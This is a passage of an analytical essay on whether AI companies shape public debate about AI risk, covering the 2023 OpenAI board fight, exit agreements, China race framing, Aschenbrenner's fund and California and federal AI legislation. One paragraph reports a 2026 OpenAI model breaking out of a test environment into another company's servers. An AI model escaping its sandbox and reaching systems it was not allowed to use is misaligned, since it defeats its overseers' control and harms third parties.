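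Alexander's second point is the most convincing. Besides Amodei's 2013 conversation with MIRI, he cites a July 2017 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. Amodei said he mainly worked on safety, feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. According to The New Yorker, Hedley proposed that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

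All this makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude, but commercial interest may still affect when and how he voices them. Lovely observed that Amodei, like Altman, presented a more optimistic view in public as his company grew. If business pressure can lead a sincere person to play down a danger, it can presumably also lead him to speak up about it when that becomes useful.

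The claim that the plots would be foolish also has some merit. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a company that stirs up fear to avoid scrutiny risks more regulation, and Zuckerberg apparently thought so too. But the hearings suggest that this risk was smaller than it looks. Senators did not try to stop Altman's industry after he told them it might do great harm.

### Ahmadzai's charge

Ten days before Alexander's essay, Atal Ahmadzai (2026) made nearly the opposite case in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* He says the alarm has nothing to do with concern for human welfare. According to the essay's subtitle, companies are orchestrating a panic to invite regulations that will protect existing power structures instead of the public.

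His main argument is about blame. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Ahmadzai complains that AI companies described the model as an autonomous agent instead of explaining their own failures, such as flawed protocols, overambitious goals and unchecked competition. He compares this with the legal fiction that a corporation is a person, which he says allowed the East India Company to plunder without anyone having to answer for it. When people say an AI has "gone rogue", they are less likely to ask who built it, who tested it and who decided the test was safe.

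The statements from 2013, 2015 and 2017 contradict Ahmadzai's claim that the fearmongering was sudden, which weakens his account of motive. He argues mostly from companies' language and the history of capitalism, neither of which can establish whether Amodei means what he says.

His point about blame holds even without the motive. A company may honestly believe that its model acts on its own and still find that description convenient. But the description doesn't have to excuse anyone. When a tiger escapes from a zoo, people accept that it acted on its own and still ask who left the gate open. If AI can escape human control, the people who build it bear more responsibility.

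### The same fear, different remedies

Alexander and Ahmadzai argue about whether the warnings are sincere. Even if Alexander is right, and most of the people who warn about extinction believe their warnings and would have believed them without the companies, that does not settle which policy to adopt. Someone who fears extinction can support MIRI's international off switch, a six-month pause, licences for the largest developers, more money for safety research, or a careful company that tries to build advanced AI first. These policies would have very different effects on OpenAI's income.

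To settle on a remedy, people who fear AI must also decide whether anyone can stop it, whether China would stop too, and who understands the technology well enough to supervise it. Companies have more influence over these beliefs than over the fear itself, and they have a direct interest in what people conclude.

At the second Senate hearing, for example, Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal mentioned that some experts wanted one and said, "I don't think it's going to happen", because AI was a gold rush. He accepted the danger but dismissed as unrealistic the remedy that would have cost the companies most. Altman had argued along similar lines at the first hearing. As Leach reads him, he did not consider the option of not building it, and offered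 only a choice between releasing AI step by step so that society could get used to it and building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once.

Blumenthal may have reached his view without any lobbyist's influence, since a pause did face enormous obstacles in 2023 and he had seen many bills fail. But this view is a better place to look for capture than the fear of extinction, because it suited every AI company, including those whose leaders thought the fear absurd.

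Amodei's case shows how hard it is to tell whether someone is steering the debate or saying what they believe. He hoped for cooperation between AI companies in 2017, long before he ran one, but cooperation is also a remedy that lets the companies keep building. Irving, who is at least as worried, told Reuters in 2026 that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

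Researchers in the wider field do not seem to have settled on the remedies that suit the companies. The 72% who wanted safety research to have a higher priority in 2024 were supporting something the companies also favour and partly sell. However, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. By then some company leaders were also asking for a slower pace, though none of them was asking to be stopped.

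## The OpenAI board fight of November 2023 and how its story changed

In 2023, while senators debated how to supervise AI companies, OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the power to dismiss the chief executive at any time. Sam Altman, who held that job, had often said in public that this power was important. In November the board dismissed him and gave its reason in one sentence, but within five days it had agreed to reinstate him. Most of the later explanations came from people with a stake in which one was believed, and much of the evidence came out only between 2024 and 2026.

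### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave his job and the board. The directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered their work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All but Sutskever were independent and held no equity in OpenAI.

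The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He quit the same day. Three more people then quit, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). When the Associated Press (2023) asked what Altman had been less than candid about, OpenAI did not immediately respond.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or anything related to the company's finances, safety or security. Meanwhile, Altman had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz that Zvi quotes. Altman says he meant to accept the dismissal until others fought back. According to his phone records, he was on calls for more than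 twelve hours a day.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati used her two days in charge to push for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at his company. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had learned of Altman's dismissal only just before the public did.

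On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had promised everyone a job. By the end of the day more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

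Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman gave up his board seat for the time being and accepted an investigation into the events.

### Three explanations

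One explanation was that the directors were frightened by a dangerous model. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported on 22 November that researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It came from a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. The story helped people who wanted the public to take AI risk seriously, and it also made OpenAI appear to have extraordinary technology. It would have helped the directors too, because fear of a catastrophe justifies a sudden dismissal better than a quarrel does, but they never gave it as their reason.

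Another account was that effective altruists had staged a coup. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor with money riding on the outcome, wrote in The Information that the directors' devotion to effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI. The story helped Altman's side because it shifted attention from his honesty to his accusers' beliefs. The timing also helped, since a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, of fraud two weeks earlier.

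People around Altman were already telling this story before the dismissal. Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Keach Hagey's 2025 Wall Street Journal article, retells her account of a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Altman had made a similar accusation years earlier. According to Dario Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had reported them for plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

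The directors said they had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. That explanation suited them, since any board that dismisses a chief executive has to say that he deserved it. But Shear, who had not taken part in the decision, wrote on Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The story of a coup by safety activists spread even though Lightcap, who was on the other side of the dispute, agreed with Shear on this point.

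### Why the directors said so little

According to Hagey, the board had counted on Murati's support. Much of its evidence came from her, and the directors thought they could not describe that evidence without exposing her as the source. Yet when they asked her to replace Altman, they did not tell even her why they had dismissed him, and she turned against them.

In *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a 2026 WNYC Studios interview with Farrow and Marantz, Farrow says Altman went to investors and told them that the board had fired him over something "vaporous". Farrow thinks the old board's lack of transparency helped Altman convince them.

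Employees could believe Altman without having been manipulated, because the board's silence was a reason to doubt its case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board with strong evidence has a 70% chance of presenting some of it within three days, and that a board without strong evidence has none to present. An employee who starts at even odds and sees three days of silence should then put the chance that the evidence is strong at 23% (0.3 divided by 1.3). If Hagey's reporting is right, employees who concluded that the board lacked strong evidence were wrong, but their conclusion was sensible given what they knew. Most accusations of capture through information concern a company that hides facts from its critics, but in this case Altman's critics hid the facts they had.

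### What the later evidence changed

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, and Altman returned to the board the same day. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes. They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

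The summary is strong evidence against the theory that the board fired Altman over a dangerous model. It also includes the finding that the old board was entitled to dismiss him, which Altman had no reason to want. It is weaker evidence on whether he deserved to be dismissed, because OpenAI never released a report. Farrow and Marantz report that the new directors narrowed the inquiry, and Zvi reads it as a search for criminal conduct that would clear Altman if it found none. Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had been briefed on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

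Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had not known OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, a line that Hetzner (2024) used in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's investment fund, had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, and had lied to other directors to get her removed after she published a paper he disliked. Taylor replied that he was disappointed that she had returned to the subject, and pointed to the review. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection.

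Toner had lost her seat in the fight, so she had reason to make Altman look bad. Hagey's article supplied other sources for much of what she had said. As Zvi summarises it, Altman claimed that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the required approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. He told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review, but the company's top lawyer denied saying so. Altman said his ownership of the investment fund was temporary and for tax reasons.

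The most serious item is that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, when McCauley had said no such thing. The board had six directors, so Altman and Brockman needed only one more vote for a tie, and a false report about one director's opinion could decide who controlled the company. Zvi thinks this is enough reason to fire any chief executive. He has sided with the board since 2023, though he says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid bias.

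Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he began in February 2024, led some of the participants to testify under oath. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer friendly to Altman. Three of Altman's allies had left the board without being replaced, which Zvi calls an "epic level of incompetence". Sutskever also said that most of the screenshots in his memo to the directors came from Murati, and that he had believed some of her reports without checking them with the people involved. His testimony helps the board's side by confirming that his complaints were about honesty and management, but it also helps Altman's side by showing that Sutskever planned the removal for when he had the votes and that part of his case was second-hand.

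He was also asked about the merger that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed that weekend, which he said he had opposed. Press reports from 2023 had already described the approach. The talks are the best evidence for the coup theory, because Anthropic had many ties to effective altruism and a merger would have put its leaders in charge. But the board contacted Anthropic after the dismissal, when it urgently needed a chief executive, and the talks soon failed. If the directors had planned to hand the company to Anthropic, they would probably have contacted it before the dismissal.

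The trial in spring 2026 produced hundreds of pages of emails, texts and notes. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that these included messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children, turned out to have passed him information about OpenAI after he left. Most of this bears on Musk's motives more than on Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's lawyers revisited Musk's failed bid for control and argued that he had sued only once he owned a competitor.

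Farrow and Marantz published their investigation in April 2026, after speaking to more than a hundred people. They obtained the memos that Sutskever and Amodei had compiled and found no single damning fact in either set. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos' contents, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". On a call after the dismissal, directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality," though Altman does not recall saying it.

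The reporters also found that Altman's rivals had been shaping the story by spreading lurid claims about his private life, in some cases through intermediaries Musk paid. Farrow spent months checking these claims and found no evidence for them. He told WNYC Studios that the claims make the substantiated criticism of Altman harder to see.

Altman answered the article in a blog post a day after the attack on his house. He called the article "incendiary" and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives", NonZero Newsletter reports. He also apologised to people he had hurt, admitted many mistakes and said he was not proud of his fear of conflict or his behaviour towards the old board, according to Kotova in *The ring of power pushes insanity*. The directors had accused him of much more than handling conflict badly.

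The directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had misled them, and at least some of them found this intolerable because of what they believed about AGI. Several of the alleged deceptions concerned safety reviews. Sutskever wrote that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". According to the passage Semafor quotes, some directors thought that Altman's role "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he could not be trusted with it. Zvi is right that nobody has produced evidence of a plot, but he goes too far when he concludes that the dismissal had nothing to do with existential risk or effective altruism.

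### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Few former employees had tried to correct the record sooner because, as Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

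The secrecy clause did the most damage to outsiders' understanding. Unless people know that a company has bought its former employees' silence, they will take that silence as a sign that the employees have nothing bad to report. Zvi writes that OpenAI used the agreements "to control people and the narrative".

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely, as executives often do. Within days OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the promises. The agreements were older than the board fight, so OpenAI did not devise them to hide it. But they applied to people who left in the months afterwards and knew most about the fight.

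Farrow and Marantz report that Murati faced a different kind of pressure after she left OpenAI in 2024 to found her own company. They write that the investor Josh Kushner, a close ally of Altman, called her and said he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". Kushner's representative says this account leaves out context, and Altman says he did not know about the call.

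### What the staff letter proves

More than nine in ten employees signed the letter. They may have had confidence in Altman, but they also had money at stake. Kushner's firm, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, about three times the $29 billion valuation in a sale earlier in 2023. OpenAI did not publish how much individual employees held.

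Suppose the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned and a 20% chance if he did not. If the stake was worthless without the sale, its expected value would be $2.7 million with Altman back and $0.6 million without him. Even an employee who thought Altman lied every day would then have had a financial incentive of about $2 million to sign. Microsoft had also removed most of the risk of signing by offering to match employees' pay if they had to leave.

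These figures depend very little on Altman's abilities. The sale was in danger because most of the staff might leave, and each employee had to guess what the others would do. Once several hundred had signed, even someone who considered Altman easy to replace could see that OpenAI would probably not survive without him, because employees expected one another to follow him. Zvi similarly writes that OpenAI could easily have continued under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it.

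Signing the employee letter that demanded Altman's return was weak evidence of trust in him. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, though she had supplied much of the evidence against him and Sutskever had collected it and voted to remove him. Neither can have changed their mind about his honesty over one weekend. They seem to have signed because they thought the company was about to collapse, and Sutskever gave its survival as his reason.

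Employees might also have signed because they believed only Altman could bring AGI safely into the world, out of loyalty to colleagues, or out of anger at directors who would not explain themselves. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressed to sign and that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft. Comparing employees who could sell shares with recent recruits who had none could help separate these motives, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. So few people refused to sign that there may be too little variation to find anything. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive and that money gave them a strong reason to, but it is almost no evidence of whether they saw Altman as a pivotal actor.

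There is better evidence that the people fighting for control held that belief. The directors who thought humanity's future was in Altman's hands plainly did. Altman wrote in 2026 of a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", and blamed "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He was commenting on the whole industry.

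### From a board that could fire to a foundation with shares

OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a "capped-profit" company since 2019. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. Farrow and Marantz report that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, who was then on the board as part of its grant, objected that this structure seriously undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. After a lawyer warned that a dissent might invite an investigation, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. If the notes are accurate, Karnofsky used his seat to oppose the structure, but outsiders had no way of knowing that he did.

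In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table uses an illustrative figure of $300 billion for the total that investors could have taken under the old caps before the nonprofit received anything.

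| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the foundation gains from the exchange if profits stay below about $405 billion and loses if they go higher. It gave up the most if OpenAI builds AGI and captures much of the world's income, the outcome the caps were meant for. OpenAI softened this with a warrant that entitles the foundation to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Defenders can also say the bottom row was never available, because investors would not have paid for the necessary computing power under a cap. Zvi accepts that the caps were unsustainable in practice, but still thinks investors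 got the uncapped profits for nothing.

The foundation formally kept strong powers, including the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a foundation committee can halt the release of a model. But all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in overruling the company they would mostly be overruling their own decisions.

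In 2023, the old board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but it lacked the support of the employees who could leave and the investor who could hire them. The restructuring did not change this. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) notes that a nonprofit board still controls OpenAI, but that its new members press for returns to investors and are unlikely to attempt another dismissal. She thinks they might restrain Altman's spending, which is normal supervision for any large company's board.

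Musk had asked the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI pay back more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, because he had known of the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury ruled only on whether Musk had met the filing deadlines, which are three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he would appeal. No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity, and this court was not asked to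 decide whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

### Capture or a struggle for control?

Who gained is the easiest of the four questions about narrative capture to answer in this case. The coup story served Altman, his investors and every employee with shares to sell. The channels of influence are also visible: investors had influence over the share sale, Microsoft offered jobs, and Altman talked to people the directors would not talk to.

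It is much harder to name anyone whose belief changed. Investors wanted Altman back on the first day, before the coup story had spread. Employees may have signed the letter without believing it. The AI safety community, which depended on OpenAI for jobs and access, did not adopt the story, and Zvi argued against it from the start. Farrow thinks Altman's return spread a broader belief that concern for safety has no place in a race with so much money at stake. Silicon Valley did move toward that view, but ChatGPT's commercial success and Donald Trump's election pushed it the same way, and Farrow offers no way to separate their effects from those of Altman's return. The five days look like an ordinary struggle for control, in which each side said what would help it and the side with the money and the staff won.

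The exit agreements fit the definition of narrative capture much better. OpenAI controlled money that former employees depended on, it made that money conditional on silence, and outsiders formed their picture of the company without hearing from them. There is now some evidence of what these people would otherwise have said. Less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up enforcing the promises of silence, eleven current and former employees, including four current ones who remained anonymous, signed an open letter that accused AI companies of withholding information about risks and asked for the right to warn the public. But some of the signatories, such as Kokotajlo, would have spoken anyway, and hundreds of other former employees were now free to criticise OpenAI and did not, perhaps because they wanted to work in the industry again or because they had no complaint.

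## 2024 to 2026: the race with China, state bills and election money

Race framing describes AI development as a contest, usually between the United States and China, that must be won. Sam Altman used it in 2017 to ask for government money. After 2024 it became one of the main arguments against American rules for AI companies, and by the end of 2025 it was appearing in campaign advertisements.

### The argument for racing

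In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, made the fullest case in a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that companies could reach AGI largely by using more computing power, and that AGI would then automate AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still compete and that the free world's survival was at stake.

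*The AI guys meet national security*, a critical essay, breaks his argument into steps. One is that governments will seize control of the work and start an arms race as soon as they see that superintelligence is more than hype, which would leave only the question of who wins.

Using this argument against regulation requires believing that China is trying to build superintelligence, that a lead of months would be decisive, and that regulation would make America lose its lead.

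The evidence on China's aims is mixed. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek says he is aiming at AGI. But a government can want AI in every factory and police station without racing to superintelligence. This objection doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects China to join the race once it understands the stakes. That makes his claim hard to test, since it could be true whether or not China is racing now.

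A decisive lead is more plausible for a country than for a company. A government has an army and can stop researchers from taking their knowledge to a rival. But a rival government can steal the work or attack the data centres, and it has more reason to do so if it believes coming second means defeat.

How much a regulation would help China in the race depends heavily on the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is two years away and that America's lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 18 months. A reporting law that slows American companies by 3% delays them by about three weeks, so there is a 4% chance that it lets China get to AGI first. For a one-year pause that China ignores, the chance is 67%. Someone can therefore accept the race argument against a pause and still find it weak against a law that makes companies publish their safety plans.

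The race argument even supports some regulation. Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). If he was right, strict security rules would help America stay ahead. He also wanted the government to take over the leading AI labs. People who cited the race to oppose state laws kept his premises but left out this conclusion.

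Critics mainly object that the race framing can create the race it describes. If each government expects the other to rush, each has a reason to rush, even if both would rather go slowly. Defenders answer that neither country can easily check what the other is doing, so one that slows down on trust may lose. Both points are fair, and they suggest that much depends on whether the two countries can verify an agreement, a question that race framing discourages people from working on.

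### Who gains from it

American AI companies buy huge numbers of chips, so they gain when the government keeps those chips from Chinese rivals or helps them get electricity and permits. They also gain as defence suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) contracts worth up to $200 million each. The race with China also gives anyone who opposes a state law for other reasons a patriotic argument against it.

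Supporters of regulation also invoke the race with China. When it announced a gift to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, Anthropic (2026) wrote that America and its allies were ahead but "that lead is tenuous". It asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against Chinese companies that copy American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so its view of China serves its commercial interests, whatever its reasons for holding it.

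The chipmaker Nvidia gains from selling to both sides of the race. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jensen Huang lobbied the Trump administration for months, and that in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. Nvidia's defenders argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. But the same administration cited American leadership when it tried to override state laws, and computing power is the one input that Aschenbrenner thought would decide the race. The race framing seems to have had more force against regulators than against Nvidia.

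### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, in late 2024. According to the German investor article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), it began with about $225 million, and its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. It bet on the chips, electricity and data centres that his essay said AI would need, and returned 193% after fees in 2025.

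The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). It had held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital, so a 15% fall in those shares would cost it 60% of that capital. In July it had to sell its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that the fund's assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion. A dollar invested in the fund at the start of 2025 would still have been worth about $5.50 at the end of September 2026, but most of the money probably came in later and did worse.

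He wrote the essay before he had the fund, so the fund can't explain why he believed it. But the essay made him famous, which helps an investor raise money. Once he owned the shares, he could profit if his forecast came true or if enough other investors believed it. He also stood to lose from any slowdown. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that talk of slower AI development, fuelled by remarks from Dario Amodei and Altman, worried investors in the autumn, when every holding in his latest filing fell.

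By November he was telling his investors that Anthropic was "shockingly cheap". His fund projected that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter constraints. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for all of 2027. The figures aren't directly comparable, because annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, but the gap is still very large.

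The fund's profits are some evidence that Aschenbrenner understood the demand for chips and power, but hardly any for the race argument, which depends on his being right about governments. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essay's dated forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it loosened export controls and made commercial deals.

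### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote the two bills that best show what companies wanted. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

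A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. He wanted the federal government to make such rules, partly to protect national security and America's lead in AI. Anthropic first asked Wiener to weaken the bill, above all by removing the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. After Wiener made several of these changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

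Anthropic supported SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

| Company | Stated view of the risk | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Blocking state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws |
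| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban; wants a national standard |
| Google | Demis Hassabis signed the statement | Opposed | Did not endorse | Asked the White House in March 2025 to override state laws on frontier AI |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg dismissed fears of a takeover | Opposed | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Set up a super PAC, partly to counter state regulation |
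| xAI | Musk says AI threatens human existence | Musk supported it | Did not endorse | Sued over Colorado's AI law |

Executives' warnings about AI did not reliably predict their companies' positions on regulation. OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had signed the extinction statement, opposed SB 1047 just as Meta did. They may have objected only to the bill's design, but a company that thinks its product could cause extinction might be expected to propose a stronger bill instead. Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed one to the California legislature in 2024.

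The two exceptions had interests as well. Musk was suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, and SB 53 changed little for it because it and its main rivals already published the kind of policy the law requires. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried that voluntary policies would settle in advance what a law would look like, and SB 53 bears them out. It made the companies' existing promises binding, so they can't quietly drop them, but it requires few new precautions.

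*Law Proofing the Future* argues that rules written for one technology tend to entrench the largest firms, because those firms care most about the details and organise best. Most of the largest firms nevertheless fought Wiener's strong bill and accepted the weak one once it had passed.

### Three attempts to override the states

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use it to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt" in The New York Times, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. By November Republicans were trying again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

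President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. The threat from those suits may have been enough to make Colorado act without any change in federal statute, though the state's own businesses and governor also had doubts about the law.

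The third attempt was bipartisan. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would have blocked certain state rules for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers of the largest models, and would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

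After the November elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. For example, if federal law gave a company 30 days to report an incident and a state gave it 15, the original bill would cancel the state's deadline, but the new version would keep it.

Industry makes a reasonable case for one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 2026 debate. In it, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that conflicting state requirements weigh most on small businesses. Some online safety laws, for example, require a company to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data it may collect to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a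 lifetime in AI" and answered that states had acted because Congress had not.

CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as the economist assumes, the estimated savings fall by about $280 billion.

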